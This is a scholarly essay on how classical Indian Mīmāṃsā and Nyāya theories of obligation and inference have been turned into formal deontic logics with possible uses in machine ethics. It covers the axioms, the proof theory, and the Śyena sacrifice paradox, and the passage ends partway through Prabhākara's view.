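# Indian philosophy of duty and logic as a resource for machine ethics: Mīmāṃsā and Nyāya in formal systems

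## Two Indian schools and the logic of obligation

Mīmāṃsā and Nyāya are two schools of classical Indian philosophy. Mīmāṃsā scholars worked out how to read the commands in the Vedas and how to act when two commands seem to conflict. Nyāya scholars worked out what makes a belief count as knowledge and an inference sound. Both schools wrote in Sanskrit and argued by rules, without logical symbols. Modern scholars have translated parts of both into formal systems, which are symbolic languages with fixed rules of proof. Formal analyses of later Nyāya texts were in print by 2008, and in 2015 a team of logicians, Sanskritists and computer scientists published the first in a series of logics built on Mīmāṃsā principles.

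Some of these researchers have had machine ethics in mind, the attempt to build software and robots whose conduct meets ethical standards. One approach is to write down what a machine must do, may do and must not do, and have a program work out what follows in a given situation. This requires deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Modern deontic logic dates from the 1950s, but Mīmāṃsā authors argued over the same notions for some two thousand years. Whether their solutions can help someone programming a machine depends on what they took a command to be, which conflicts they met, and what they assumed about the text they were interpreting.

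### Commands without an author

The Vedas are the sacred texts of Hinduism. Mīmāṃsā authors cared chiefly about the Brāhmaṇas, the portions that prescribe sacrifices, which mix commands with myths and speculation about the ritual. They treated the commands as the core and the rest as subsidiary. Freschi, Ciabattoni and colleagues, in *Understanding Prescriptive Texts* (2017), conclude that for Mīmāṃsā the Vedas are an authority only insofar as they convey what one must do.

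Mīmāṃsā philosophers held that the Vedas had no author, human or divine. They therefore could not interpret an obscure command by asking what its author meant to achieve, as a judge can with a statute. Van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2022) note in *Deontic Paradoxes in Mīmāṃsā Logics* that Vedic commands are self-contained and immutable, so that even valid reasoning from them yields no further Vedic command. Mīmāṃsā philosophers also assumed that the commands were consistent. When two seemed to conflict, as when one prescribes the Śyena, a sacrifice meant to kill an enemy, and another forbids harm to any living being, they concluded that they had misinterpreted the text.

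Mīmāṃsā authors could not settle such cases by appealing to a lawgiver's purpose or by repealing either command, so they needed rules of interpretation, called metarules, that would give the same answer whoever applied them. Van Berkel and colleagues contrast this with the Talmud, where, on the account they cite, the reasoning depends on a rabbi who applies it. Independence from the interpreter makes the Mīmāṃsā material attractive to logicians, but it also limits where the metarules can be used. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025), in *Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions*, point out that metarules work on a closed body of rules and can hardly be applied in a conversation, where new information keeps arriving and reinterpretation is always possible. The instructions that people give a machine while using it look more like a conversation than like the Vedas.

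The school's founding text is Jaimini's *Mīmāṃsā Sūtra*, a collection of aphorisms from about 250 BCE. All later authors also accepted Śabara's commentary on it. Van Berkel and colleagues place Śabara around the 5th century CE, while Freschi and colleagues say only the first centuries CE. The school split in the 7th century, when Kumārila founded the Bhāṭṭa sub-school and his younger contemporary Prabhākara founded the Prābhākara sub-school. In the 8th century, Maṇḍana wrote independent treatises on the nature of prescriptions and reworked the Bhāṭṭa position. The three disagreed about what a command is. Prabhākara held that people act on a command because it is a command and they recognise that it is addressed to them, while Maṇḍana held that a command amounts to the information that an action is a means to a result.

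These authors used the metarules in debate, often expressing them in a vivid phrase, but never listed them in an introductory chapter, so modern scholars have to work them out from the cases. Śabara's commentary follows a fixed pattern: a topic, a problem, a first answer, a reply, and a conclusion. Freschi and colleagues observe that all the parties to these debates appeal to rules and argue mostly over which rule applies. They allow that the authors might have improvised a solution for each problem, but think this less likely, partly because jurists later applied the metarules to legal texts as if this needed no defence.

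Freschi and colleagues sort the metarules into hermeneutic, linguistic and deontic ones. The sorting is modern, and the groups overlap.

Hermeneutic metarules help a reader identify where a command begins and ends, and what belongs to it. Under one metarule, every command must convey something new. Mīmāṃsā authors therefore read "One should eat the five five-nailed animals" as a ban on eating any other animal, since people are inclined to eat meat anyway. Another metarule separates what a command newly prescribes from what it merely refers to. A sacrificer told to wipe "the goblet" wipes every goblet, because the word only refers to objects already part of the sacrifice, but one told to kill "a piece of cattle" kills exactly one, because the command newly prescribes the animal.

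Linguistic metarules concern how Sanskrit works, both in the Vedas and elsewhere. For example, words keep their ordinary meaning as far as possible, and a string of words counts as one prescriptive sentence if it conveys one purpose.

Deontic metarules concern obligation itself. Under one of them, if an action is obligatory, any other actions it involves are obligatory too. Śabara relies on this rule when he explains that one must study the Veda before enquiring into duty, because the enquiry will involve discussing Vedic passages. Some deontic metarules translate directly into axioms, but Freschi and colleagues remark that the distinction between the goblet and the cattle disappears when one tries to express it in logical terms. Mīmāṃsā interpreters must therefore do much of their work on a command before it can be formalized.

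The Sanskrit word for a metarule, *nyāya*, is also the name of the other school, which can make titles confusing. The *Mīmāṃsā Nyāya Prakāśa* ("Light on the Rules of Mīmāṃsā") is a Mīmāṃsā primer, whereas Jayanta's *Nyāyamañjarī* is a work of the Nyāya school. Nyāya authors wrote chiefly about knowledge. They recognised four reliable sources of it (*pramāṇa*): perception, inference, comparison and testimony. They also studied the form of a sound argument and the faults that spoil one. Scholars usually date the later, more technical phase, Navya-Nyāya ("new Nyāya"), from Gaṅgeśa in the 14th century. Logicians began to formalise Navya-Nyāya before anyone made a comparable effort on Mīmāṃsā. Freschi and colleagues suggest that this may be because nobody who knew both Sanskrit and mathematical logic well had worked intensively on Mīmāṃsā.

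### Duties, desires and sanctions

Every Vedic command is addressed to those who meet its condition of eligibility (*adhikāra*), which can include a status, the ability to perform the act, or a desire for its result. The duty to recite the Vedas falls only on initiated men of the three highest classes. The command to perform the Full- and New-Moon Sacrifices applies to those who desire heaven. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi conclude that, in logical terms, every Mīmāṃsā command is conditional. They write such commands as O(φ/ψ), "φ is obligatory given ψ", so the first example becomes O(recite the Vedas/initiated).

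Duties also differ in how strictly they bind. A fixed duty, such as a daily sacrifice, is one a person must perform in any case. An occasional duty binds just as firmly, but only once a particular event occurs, such as the birth of a son. An elective duty applies only to people who want its particular result. The Kārīrī sacrifice, for example, is performed to bring rain. On the common Mīmāṃsā view, someone who wants rain can still skip the sacrifice, and the only consequence is going without the rain. Prabhākara held instead that the desire only identifies whom the command addresses, so anyone who wants rain is as strictly obliged to perform the Kārīrī as any daily sacrifice. Two readers could therefore agree on a command's wording and on whom it addresses, but disagree about whether a person who ignores it has failed in a duty.

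Prohibitions are a separate category. Some hold throughout a person's life and others only within a sacrifice, a difference van Berkel and colleagues illustrate with "don't kill" and "don't dress informally". In standard Western systems, forbidding an act is the same as obliging people to abstain from it. Mīmāṃsā authors denied this, using lying as one of their examples.

If the command about lying is a prohibition, someone who lies is liable to a sanction, typically bad karma, and someone who tells the truth avoids the sanction but gets no reward. If it is instead an obligation not to lie, someone who keeps it earns a reward. Someone who lies misses the reward but risks no sanction, as Freschi explains for negative obligations in general in *Mīmāṃsā and Dharmaśāstra Sources on Permissions*. An observer might see no difference between two people who tell the truth under these two commands.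 Van Berkel and colleagues report that the difference is a mental act, the resolve not to lie, and that this resolve is what leads to the reward.

The scheme is slightly hard to reconcile with fixed duties. If someone who breaks an obligation loses only the reward, it is unclear why nobody may skip the daily sacrifice, and Mīmāṃsā authors gave different reasons for this rule.

### The modern logic of obligation

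The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright introduced modern deontic logic in 1951. Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the simplest system in that tradition and still the usual point of comparison. It adds one operator, Oφ ("it is obligatory that φ"), to propositional logic. Two axioms and a rule govern this operator.

- Axiom K: O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ). If it is obligatory that φ implies ψ, and φ is obligatory, then ψ is obligatory.
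- Axiom D: ¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ). Nothing is obligatory together with its negation.
- The rule: if φ is a theorem, so is Oφ.

SDL defines prohibition and permission in terms of obligation. "Forbidden" is O¬φ and "permitted" is ¬O¬φ, so the two readings of the command about lying become the same formula. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations. Deleting it allows them, but a single conflict then makes everything obligatory and everything forbidden, a result also found in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. Since φ → (¬φ → ψ) is a logical truth, the rule makes it obligatory, and two applications of K then take us from Oφ and O¬φ to Oψ, for any ψ.

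SDL also fails on contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect only once someone has broken another norm. In the encyclopedia's example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday. You ought to keep the promise (Ok), and it ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise (O(k → ¬a)). If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise (¬k → Oa). You do not keep it (¬k). There is no real conflict in this situation, but SDL derives a contradiction from it. Ok and O(k → ¬a) give O¬a by axiom K, while ¬k and ¬k → Oa give Oa, and axiom D rules out having both O¬a and Oa.

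Conditional obligation, also called dyadic obligation, keeps the circumstances apart. O(¬a/k) means that you ought not to apologise if you kept your promise, and O(a/¬k) means that you ought to apologise if you broke it. Both formulas can hold without contradiction. It is harder to say when a reasoner may drop the condition and conclude that you ought to apologise unconditionally. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones allow this step only when the condition has become a fixed fact and both apologising and not apologising are still possible. Other systems set different requirements. Logicians who formalise Mīmāṃsā write eligibility as the condition, after the slash.

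Computer scientists met the same problems in multi-agent systems, in which several programs act with some independence and affect one another. In a normative multi-agent system, explicit norms govern the agents' behaviour. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, suggest that artificial agents may need norms to collaborate with humans, because norms are a key element of human social intelligence. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe systems in which agents use norms to decide how to behave, and systems that enforce norms on them. An agent can typically break a norm as well as follow it, since a prohibition would be unnecessary if the agent were unable to do the forbidden thing. The designer therefore has to use contrary-to-duty obligations to specify what an agent must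 do after breaking a norm.

### From a blog post to a funded project

In 2014, the Sanskritist Elisa Freschi made an early proposal to connect Mīmāṃsā with machines in *Possible applications of Mīmāṃsā deontics*, a short post on the Indian Philosophy Blog. She was responding to an article by the computer scientists Swarat Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi. They had argued that self-driving cars will almost certainly face situations where they cannot avoid harming someone, and that software for allocating resources must ignore some facts about people, such as party membership, while using others. They also imagined a battlefield drone with an obligation it cannot fulfil. Presumably the drone should still meet its other obligations, but in classical deontic logic the impossible obligation amounts to an inconsistency, which makes every other consideration moot.

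Freschi gave two reasons for looking to India. The first was that deontic logic had developed mainly in Northern Europe and the United States, so a system from elsewhere would probably have different biases, and combining the two might produce something more comprehensive. This reason would apply to almost any tradition with a developed theory of norms. The second was more specific. Mīmāṃsā has a hierarchy of obligations, and a logic that gives obligations different weights need not break down when a minor one is not met.

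A commenter on the post remarked that deontic logicians seem to follow Kant in assuming that ought implies can, in which case the drone no longer has an obligation it cannot fulfil. Freschi answered that a robust logic is still needed to determine what the drone should do in circumstances nobody can completely foresee. That is a fair argument for a better deontic logic, but not yet for a Mīmāṃsā one. Mīmāṃsā also has its own version of "ought implies can", which Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi trace to a metarule.

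The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) gave €628,200 to a larger project, *Reasoning Tools for Deontic logic and Applications to Indian Sacred Texts*. The logician Agata Ciabattoni of TU Wien led it from May 2017 to October 2022, with Freschi, then at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, as co-leader. The fund classes the project as 55% mathematical logic, 40% Indology and 5% artificial intelligence.

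Those proportions match the project's plan. The team meant to extract the deontic logic that Mīmāṃsā authors had used without spelling it out, and to develop general methods for turning axioms into proof systems and theorem provers. The tools might serve other fields, but in the project they were meant to help explain how Mīmāṃsā authors interpreted the Vedas. WWTF's German summary lists computer ethics among the other questions for which the results may matter, and the Austrian Academy of Sciences expects the tools to help in machine ethics and legal informatics. One guiding question of *Deontic Reasoning*, a VCLA workshop in Vienna that Ciabattoni and Freschi helped to organise, was what ancient analyses can teach people who want to build ethical machines.

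TU Wien's press release of 29 January 2018, *Indian Sacred Texts and the Logic of Computer Ethics*, put machine ethics first, opening with the question of whether we can teach ethical behaviour to machines. The university said that computer scientists were analysing the Vedas with mathematical logic for the first time, that they had proved Prabhākara right about the Śyena, and that a deontic logic of this kind could help to teach ethics to computers. The claim to be first was slightly overstated, since Freschi and colleagues had themselves credited a 2001 attempt by a scholar named Horn, though it dealt with only one Mīmāṃsā prescription.

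Ciabattoni's example in the release was a self-driving car that cannot avoid hurting somebody and must choose whom. "Do not harm anybody" gives no guidance there, and the university's answer was that certain rules must be combined, much as in the Vedas, to reach the logical solution. But a logic can combine only the rules it is given. If none of them bears on the choice between the possible victims, a metarule for reconciling commands cannot settle it. Mīmāṃsā authors could keep searching for the right reading because they assumed that the Vedas were consistent, an assumption that people who write rules for cars cannot make about their own rules.

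## The first Mīmāṃsā logic: from principles of interpretation to axioms

The Vienna team's first logic covers only obligation and leaves prohibition and permission for later. Ciabattoni, Freschi and colleagues (2015) named it basic Mīmāṃsā deontic logic (bMDL) in *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic*. They considered about 200 metarules, some 50 of them deontic, and condensed their findings into three axioms.

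Most Mīmāṃsā texts have no English translation, so a Sanskritist first finds and translates a passage in which an author applies a metarule. The team then removes the ritual detail, states the reasoning as a general principle, and writes the principle as a formula. In one example from van Berkel and colleagues, the reasoning underlies a comparison of a prescription and its fulfilment to a master and his servants. The team justifies using logic by arguing that Mīmāṃsā authors had a rigorous theory of inference and watched for breaches of it. Kumārila, for example, compared a text transmitted reliably from an unreliable origin to a line of truthful blind people passing on information about colours.

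The language of bMDL has the usual connectives of propositional logic, the conditional obligation O(φ/ψ), and a necessity operator, □. The formula □φ means that φ holds in all relevant circumstances. For example, □ applies to the statement that anyone who harms a man harms a living being, but not to the statement that one person harms another, which may be true only by accident. A desire appears as a condition and is not analysed further, so the command about the Full- and New-Moon Sacrifices becomes O(perform the sacrifices/desire heaven). For a duty without conditions the team writes O(φ/⊤), where ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true and its opposite, ⊥, for one that is always false.

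### Three principles and their sources

The first axiom concerns what a duty brings with it:

(1) (□(φ → ψ) ∧ O(φ/θ)) → O(ψ/θ)

In words, if φ cannot come about without ψ, and φ is obligatory given θ, then ψ is obligatory given θ. The main source is the *Tantrarahasya*, a late treatise by Rāmānujācārya. He writes that when no other prescriptions establish the various requirements of a duty, the one prescription available creates the missing ones. The team abstracts this into the principle that if accomplishing X presupposes accomplishing Y, the obligation to perform X also prescribes Y.

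The principle becomes broader at each step. Rāmānujācārya was writing only about requirements that nothing else prescribes. The abstract version drops this restriction, and the formula then covers every necessary consequence of an obligatory act, whether or not anyone would call it a requirement.

Freschi and colleagues offer two more sources for the axiom. One is Śabara's argument, already mentioned, for studying the Veda before enquiring into duty. The other is the jurist Nārāyaṇa Bhaṭṭa's argument that if one ought to sentence even a Brahmin murderer to death, one ought all the more to sentence any other murderer to death. This second argument fits the axiom less well, because executing a Brahmin does not involve executing anybody else. The argument compares two offenders, whereas the axiom is about what a single act presupposes.

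The second axiom rules out incompatible duties:

(2) □(ψ → ¬φ) → ¬(O(φ/θ) ∧ O(ψ/θ))

If ψ excludes φ, then φ and ψ are not both obligatory given θ. This axiom comes from the "half-hen" metarule, which Kumārila uses in discussing the Smṛtis, texts whose prescriptions Mīmāṃsā authors derive from the Vedas. He argues that if the Smṛtis have no authority, we must reject them altogether, because accepting them in part would create a "half-hen" situation. Mīmāṃsā authors applied the metarule in many contexts without defining it. The team's general statement is that if two purposes exclude each other, and one is obliged to use a thing for the first, one cannot be obliged to use it for the second at the same time.

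Kumārila's verse is about whether to trust a body of texts, so applying it to duties relies on the metarule's wider use. The resulting axiom resembles axiom D of SDL, but it applies only when both duties have the same condition θ. A duty to do φ in one situation is therefore compatible with a duty to avoid φ in another, so a consistent reading of the commands about the Śyena remains possible.

The third axiom is about the conditions themselves:

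(3) (□((ψ → θ) ∧ (θ → ψ)) ∧ O(φ/ψ)) → O(φ/θ)

If ψ and θ necessarily hold in exactly the same cases, and φ is obligatory given ψ, then φ is obligatory given θ. Freschi and colleagues say that Śabara "seems to imply" this principle when he argues that people should perform sacrifices if they have heard the Vedic injunctions, that only members of the three higher classes can hear them, and that members of those classes therefore have to sacrifice.

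Their caution is justified. Only the higher classes can hear the Veda, so everyone who has heard it belongs to those classes. But the two conditions are equivalent only if everyone in those classes has also heard it, which Śabara has to assume. The link is also a social rule, so the box in the axiom has to cover more than logical necessity.

Freschi and colleagues test the axioms by checking whether other Mīmāṃsā principles follow from them. One, from Śabara's discussion of the Agnihotra sacrifice, is that once a passage contains a prescription, further prescriptions to the same effect are futile. In bMDL, O(φ/θ) ∧ O(φ/θ) is equivalent to O(φ/θ). But this is weak evidence for the axioms, because in classical logic any statement is equivalent to itself said twice. The equivalence also conflicts with another metarule, under which a person who wants more than one result from an elective sacrifice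 must repeat its auxiliary acts. Freschi and colleagues suggest adding a second kind of "and" for cases where repetition matters.

Other metarules need a richer language than bMDL. One requires that the person who has a duty be the one the prescription identifies, and expressing it takes quantifiers such as "for all". Others concern the order of actions in time. A sacrificer who must sprinkle, thresh and recite a mantra over rice, barley and millet can finish each action on all three grains before starting the next action, or finish all three actions on one grain before moving to the next grain. Each order has its own metarule, but bMDL cannot distinguish the two orders.

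### Why the base is classical logic

The team also had to choose a logic for "and", "or" and "not". The main candidates were classical logic and intuitionistic logic. Classical logic accepts proof by contradiction (*reductio ad absurdum*), which establishes that a statement is true by showing that it cannot be false, while intuitionistic logic does not.

Their evidence is a passage in Jayanta's *Nyāyamañjarī*. Jayanta is replying to Buddhist opponents who accused his side of putting two contradictory aspects in one thing. He explains that in a real contradiction, when we deny one alternative, we know the other to be true. His example is a shiny object that is either silver or mother-of-pearl. Let the two alternatives be φ and ¬φ. Denying φ gives us ¬φ, and denying ¬φ gives us φ. The second case lets us pass from ¬¬φ to φ, a step an intuitionist would reject.

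Jayanta belonged to the Nyāya school, though Freschi and colleagues cite research showing that he knew Mīmāṃsā well and represented it reliably. His example also fits the logical point only loosely, since a shiny object might be neither silver nor mother-of-pearl. Van Berkel and colleagues add that various examples in Mīmāṃsā texts implicitly assume both reductio and the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. These examples support the choice of classical logic better than one sentence from Jayanta does. Intuitionistic logic was an available alternative, since the logicians Michael Abraham, Dov Gabbay and Uri Schild had based their deontic logic of the Talmud on it.

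### What the sequent calculus adds

Axioms define a logic compactly but give little help in finding proofs. Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore turned theirs into a sequent calculus. A sequent such as φ, ψ ⇒ χ means that if everything on the left holds, something on the right holds. If the right side is empty, the left side is contradictory. Leaving aside the boxed formulas that each rule carries along, the rules for obligation are:

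- Mon: from φ ⇒ θ, ψ ⇒ χ and χ ⇒ ψ, infer O(φ/ψ) ⇒ O(θ/χ).
- D₁: from φ ⇒ (with nothing on the right), infer O(φ/ψ) ⇒.
- D₂: from φ, θ ⇒ together with ψ ⇒ χ and χ ⇒ ψ, infer O(φ/ψ), O(θ/χ) ⇒.

Mon combines the first and third axioms. D₂ corresponds to the second, and D₁ is the special case of D₂ in which the two duties are the same.

Ciabattoni and colleagues proved cut elimination for their calculus, which means that a proof never needs a lemma that shares nothing with its conclusion. A program would have no good way to guess such lemmas. Without them, every formula in a proof is part of the formula being proved, so a program can work backwards from the conclusion with only finitely many different sequents to try. Boxed formulas remain from step to step, so the search could loop. The program therefore records the sequents it has visited and abandons any line of search that returns to one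 of them. The search always ends, so bMDL is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. The time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

When a proof search fails, its histories can serve as the possible worlds of a finite model in which the formula is false. These models use neighbourhood semantics. Each world has a list of pairs (X, Y), where X and Y are sets of worlds, and a pair on the list means that the worlds in X count as compliance in situation Y. O(φ/ψ) is true at a world if that world's list includes the pair (accessible φ-worlds, accessible ψ-worlds). The axioms become conditions on the lists. If (X, Y) is on a list, so is every pair (Z, Y) where X is a subset of Z. X is never empty, and no list pairs both X and its complement with the same Y. Someone who disputes whether a duty follows from certain commands can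 therefore get either a proof or a concrete situation in which the commands hold and the duty does not.

Jaimini states that the Veda is for the purpose of action, and that whatever in it does not aim at an action is meaningless. Ciabattoni and colleagues infer that every prescription should promote an action. No action can bring about a logical contradiction, so no prescription can command one. In the calculus, this result is written ¬O(⊥/θ) and can be proved in three lines.

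1. ⊥ ⇒. What is always false is contradictory, and the calculus accepts this without proof.
2. O(⊥/θ) ⇒. This follows from line 1 by D₁.
3. ⇒ ¬O(⊥/θ). This follows from line 2 by the rule for negation.

The axioms give the same result. Since ⊥ implies everything, it implies ¬⊥, so substituting ⊥ for both φ and ψ in axiom 2 yields ¬(O(⊥/θ) ∧ O(⊥/θ)), which is equivalent to ¬O(⊥/θ).

The theorem captures only a small part of Jaimini's point, though, because it excludes only contradictions, while he excluded everything that does not aim at an action. It allows O(⊤/θ), a command to bring about what is true anyway, and this gap later caused problems.

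### Necessity without a source

All three axioms contain the box, but the team found no passage that gives its properties. According to Freschi and colleagues, disputes with Buddhist epistemologists kept Mīmāṃsā authors from treating necessity as separate from certainty. The team therefore chose between two standard modal logics, S4 and S5. In S4, whatever is necessary is true, and is necessarily necessary. S5 adds that whatever is possible is necessarily possible.

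Ciabattoni and colleagues chose S4 for simplicity and because they had found no principle that required the stronger properties of S5. Freschi and colleagues added that S4 seemed to match the Mīmāṃsā concept best. Van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2021) switched to S5 in *The Gentle Murder Paradox in Sanskrit Philosophy*. They explained that earlier work had used S4 for its simpler proof theory, and that they now used necessary statements mainly for facts that hold in every situation under discussion, such as the fact that causing a death is a way of harming. They noted that the switch makes the third axiom redundant, though they kept it on their list. If necessity means truth in every world of a model, necessarily equivalent conditions hold in the same set of worlds, and neighbourhood semantics considers only that set.

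The switch required more work in proof theory. Mahler (2023), in *Analytic proof theory for deontic Mīmāṃsā logic*, proved cut elimination for the later logics of Prabhākara and Kumārila using hypersequents, which let a proof handle several sequents side by side.

Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi nevertheless maintain that the team's logics rest solely on principles extracted from Mīmāṃsā texts. That is reasonable for the obligation operator but too strong for the logic as a whole, because what one act "presupposes" depends on the box.

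Van Berkel and colleagues report that bMDL without the box is identical to the two-place version of MD, a deontic logic that the philosopher Brian Chellas described in 1980. Mīmāṃsā authors and modern logicians may have reached the same principles independently. Or the people who turned the passages into general principles, who already knew the modern systems, may have interpreted loose passages to fit familiar axioms. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Either way, any distinctive Mīmāṃsā contribution to deontic logic has to come from what the team added afterwards.

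### Repairing the first axiom

One addition was a version of "ought implies can". Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2023), in *Disambiguating permissions*, found it in two places. Kumārila holds that commands to perform complicated sacrifices for the sake of heaven address only men able to perform them. Śabara discusses a sentence that seems to forbid kindling the fire on the ground, in the sky or in heaven. He denies that it is a prohibition, because nobody can kindle a fire in the sky or in heaven. The new axiom covers obligations and prohibitions alike, with ◇ for "it is possible that":

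(O(φ/ψ) ∨ F(φ/ψ)) → (◇(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ ¬□φ)

If φ is obligatory or forbidden given ψ, then φ and ψ are possible together, and φ is not necessary. People must be able both to follow a command and to break it. Together with the first axiom of bMDL, this leads to a contradiction as soon as there is a single duty:

1. Suppose that O(φ/θ), for any φ and θ.
2. Everything implies what is always true, so □(φ → ⊤).
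3. By axiom 1, O(⊤/θ).
4. By the new axiom, ¬□⊤.
5. But ⊤ is necessarily true, so □⊤, which contradicts line 4.

The repair is to add a proviso to axiom 1:

(□(φ → ψ) ∧ O(φ/θ) ∧ ¬□ψ) → O(ψ/θ)

If an act is obligatory, whatever it presupposes is also obligatory, unless that is necessarily the case anyway. This exception blocks line 3. The matching axiom for prohibitions, under which an act is forbidden if it necessarily involves a forbidden one, needed a similar repair. Since ⊥ implies every forbidden act, ⊥ would be forbidden, and the new axiom would then imply that ⊥ is possible. The revised version applies only to possible acts.

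Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi justify both changes on the grounds that the old axioms led to contradictions. They cite no passage for the provisos, but the first agrees with a metarule the team had known from early on, that every command must convey something new. A command to make ⊤ true conveys nothing new, so the original axiom was too broad even for the Mīmāṃsā material the team had already collected. They noticed this only when the axiom conflicted with another one.

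The repaired version may still be too broad. In their 2025 article, the same three authors reject a similar rule for permissions, mainly because they have not found one in the texts. They also point out that eating meat implies being alive, so permission to eat meat in an emergency would imply permission to be alive, which is meaningless because we have no control over it. The same objection applies to duties. Performing a sacrifice also implies being alive, so anyone with a duty to sacrifice would have a duty to be alive, unless we count being alive as necessary.

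### General duties and special cases

The third axiom of bMDL, however, is very restrictive. It transfers a duty from one condition to another only if the two are equivalent. In an example from van Berkel and colleagues, a ritual that is obligatory for all bachelors is also obligatory for all unmarried men, but not necessarily for all unmarried blonde men.

This holds even for duties without conditions. O(φ/wartime) does not follow from O(φ/⊤), which Ciabattoni and colleagues read as "φ is obligatory provided anything is the case", although most people would take such a duty to apply in wartime too. The restriction allows for exceptions. Suppose that φ is obligatory in general and ¬φ is obligatory given ψ. If general duties always carried over, φ would also be obligatory given ψ, and axiom 2 would turn every such exception into a contradiction. In bMDL, anyone who wants a general duty to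 hold in a particular situation therefore has to restate it for that situation. The team later found a way to carry general duties over except where a more specific command conflicts with them.

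## The Śyena sacrifice: three accounts of one conflict between commands

The Śyena is a one-day ritual in which the sacrificer offers Soma, a ritual drink, to bring about an enemy's death. Unlike an animal sacrifice, the ritual itself involves no violence. The Vienna team used the long Mīmāṃsā debate about it to test its logics. Kumārila, Prabhākara and Maṇḍana agreed that nobody should perform the sacrifice, but disagreed about how to reconcile this with the command that prescribes it.

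Van Berkel and colleagues reduce the controversy to four statements:

- A: Whoever desires to kill an enemy should sacrifice with the Śyena.
- B: One should not harm any living being.
- C: Performing the Śyena causes someone's death.
- D: Causing someone's death is harm.

A and B are translations of Sanskrit commands, while C and D come from Mīmāṃsā arguments about the ritual. For the wording of B, Freschi and colleagues cite passages in the *Mahābhārata*, an epic, and in later commentaries, but Mīmāṃsā authors treated B as a command of the Veda. A Vedic command outranks one from any other text, so A would prevail if B came only from the epic.

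### How the contradiction arises

Deriving a contradiction in SDL also requires a person who desires to kill. Let k stand for "desires to kill", s for "performs the Śyena" and h for "does harm".

1. k → Os. This is A.
2. O¬h. This is B.
3. k. Someone desires to kill an enemy.
4. Os, from lines 1 and 3.
5. O(s → h). C and D together make s → h a fixed truth, and we treat it as SDL treats a theorem.
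6. Oh, from lines 4 and 5 by axiom K.
7. Lines 2 and 6 contradict axiom D.

Ciabattoni and colleagues maintain that any reasonable formalisation in SDL ends this way, but writing A as O(k → s) does not. Lines 2 and 5 then give O¬s, which together with O(k → s) gives O¬k, so one ought not to desire to kill. But in SDL, O¬k makes O(k → ψ) true for every ψ, including ¬s. A would then direct would-be killers towards the Śyena no more than away from it.

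In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published a puzzle with almost the same structure, now called the gentle murder paradox. Its premises are that you ought not to kill, that if you kill, you ought to kill gently, that killing gently is killing, and that you do kill. In SDL, it follows that you ought to kill gently and then, by axiom K, that you ought to kill.

The condition in Forrester's gentle murder puzzle is an act, whereas in A it is a desire. The killing and the gentle killing are a single event, so we cannot resolve the puzzle by assigning the two duties to different times. We could at least try this with the Śyena, since the desire comes before the ritual. Modern logicians read Forrester's puzzle either as a real clash of obligations or as a contrary-to-duty obligation, and van Berkel and colleagues find both readings in the Mīmāṃsā debate. Prabhākara treated the Śyena command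 as contrary-to-duty, while Maṇḍana accepted that there was a real dilemma.

### Different conditions, no contradiction

Since bMDL has only obligations, Ciabattoni and colleagues wrote B as an obligation not to harm, O(¬harm/⊤). They wrote A as O(Śyena/desire) and put the links from the Śyena to harm under the necessity operator □. The first axiom then yields O(harm/desire), because performing the Śyena involves harm. By the second axiom, this conflicts with O(¬harm/desire) but not with B, whose condition is ⊤ rather than "desire".

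Ciabattoni and colleagues also proved that no other derivation from the four formulas leads to a contradiction. They searched exhaustively for a proof of the sequent with these formulas on the left and ⊥ on the right, and found none. They use the term "outer consistency" to mean that the logic stays free of contradiction when one adds the commands of a particular case.

The result depends on general duties in bMDL not carrying over to special situations. But "harm no living being" is surely meant to apply to people who want to kill. If we add this duty as O(¬harm/desire), the second axiom gives a contradiction. Van Berkel and colleagues acknowledge that the later logics of Prabhākara and Kumārila are so weak that commands can contradict each other only if their contents conflict and their conditions are exactly equivalent. The absence of a contradiction in these logics is therefore only modest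 reassurance that the Śyena commands do not conflict.

### Eight possible worlds

In 2021 and 2022 the team built a separate logic for each author. Prabhākara's logic adds a prohibition operator, F, to bMDL, so B becomes F(harm/⊤). Since he regarded elective commands as binding, A remains O(Śyena/desire). Kumārila's logic has a further operator, E, for elective sacrifices, so A becomes E(Śyena/desire).

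The same model works for both. C and D allow four courses of events: no harm, harm without a death, a death without the Śyena, and the Śyena. Each can occur with or without the desire to kill, so the model has eight worlds.

| World | Desire to kill | What happens | Broken, for Prabhākara | Broken, for Kumārila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | no harm | nothing | nothing |
| w2 | no | harm without a death | B | B |
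| w3 | no | a death without the Śyena | B | B |
| w4 | no | the Śyena | B | B |
| w5 | yes | no harm | A | nothing |
| w6 | yes | harm without a death | A and B | B |
| w7 | yes | a death without the Śyena | A and B | B |
| w8 | yes | the Śyena | B | B |

In this model, the lists used by the neighbourhood semantics are the same at every world. On the prohibition list, a pair (X, Y) means that the worlds in X count as violations in situation Y. B is true because this list contains every pair (X, all eight worlds) in which X is a subset of the harm worlds {w2, w3, w4, w6, w7, w8}. A is true because another list contains every pair (V, {w5, w6, w7, w8}) in which V includes {w4, w8}, the worlds where someone performs the Śyena. For Prabhākara this is the obligation list, while for Kumārila it is a separate list for electives and the obligation list is empty. The 2015 paper also has {w4, w8} in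 the pairs for A, but the 2021 and 2022 papers print {w2, w6}, which does not match their own list of Śyena worlds.

### Prabhākara: a duty nobody should come to have

For Prabhākara, only w1 is acceptable. Van Berkel and colleagues explain that he took a desire to be an irreversible decision, so A applies to people who have already decided to kill, which makes A a contrary-to-duty obligation. Śālikanātha, the leading Prābhākara author of the 9th century, argued that the desire to harm is itself forbidden, and that therefore nobody should ever come under the obligation.

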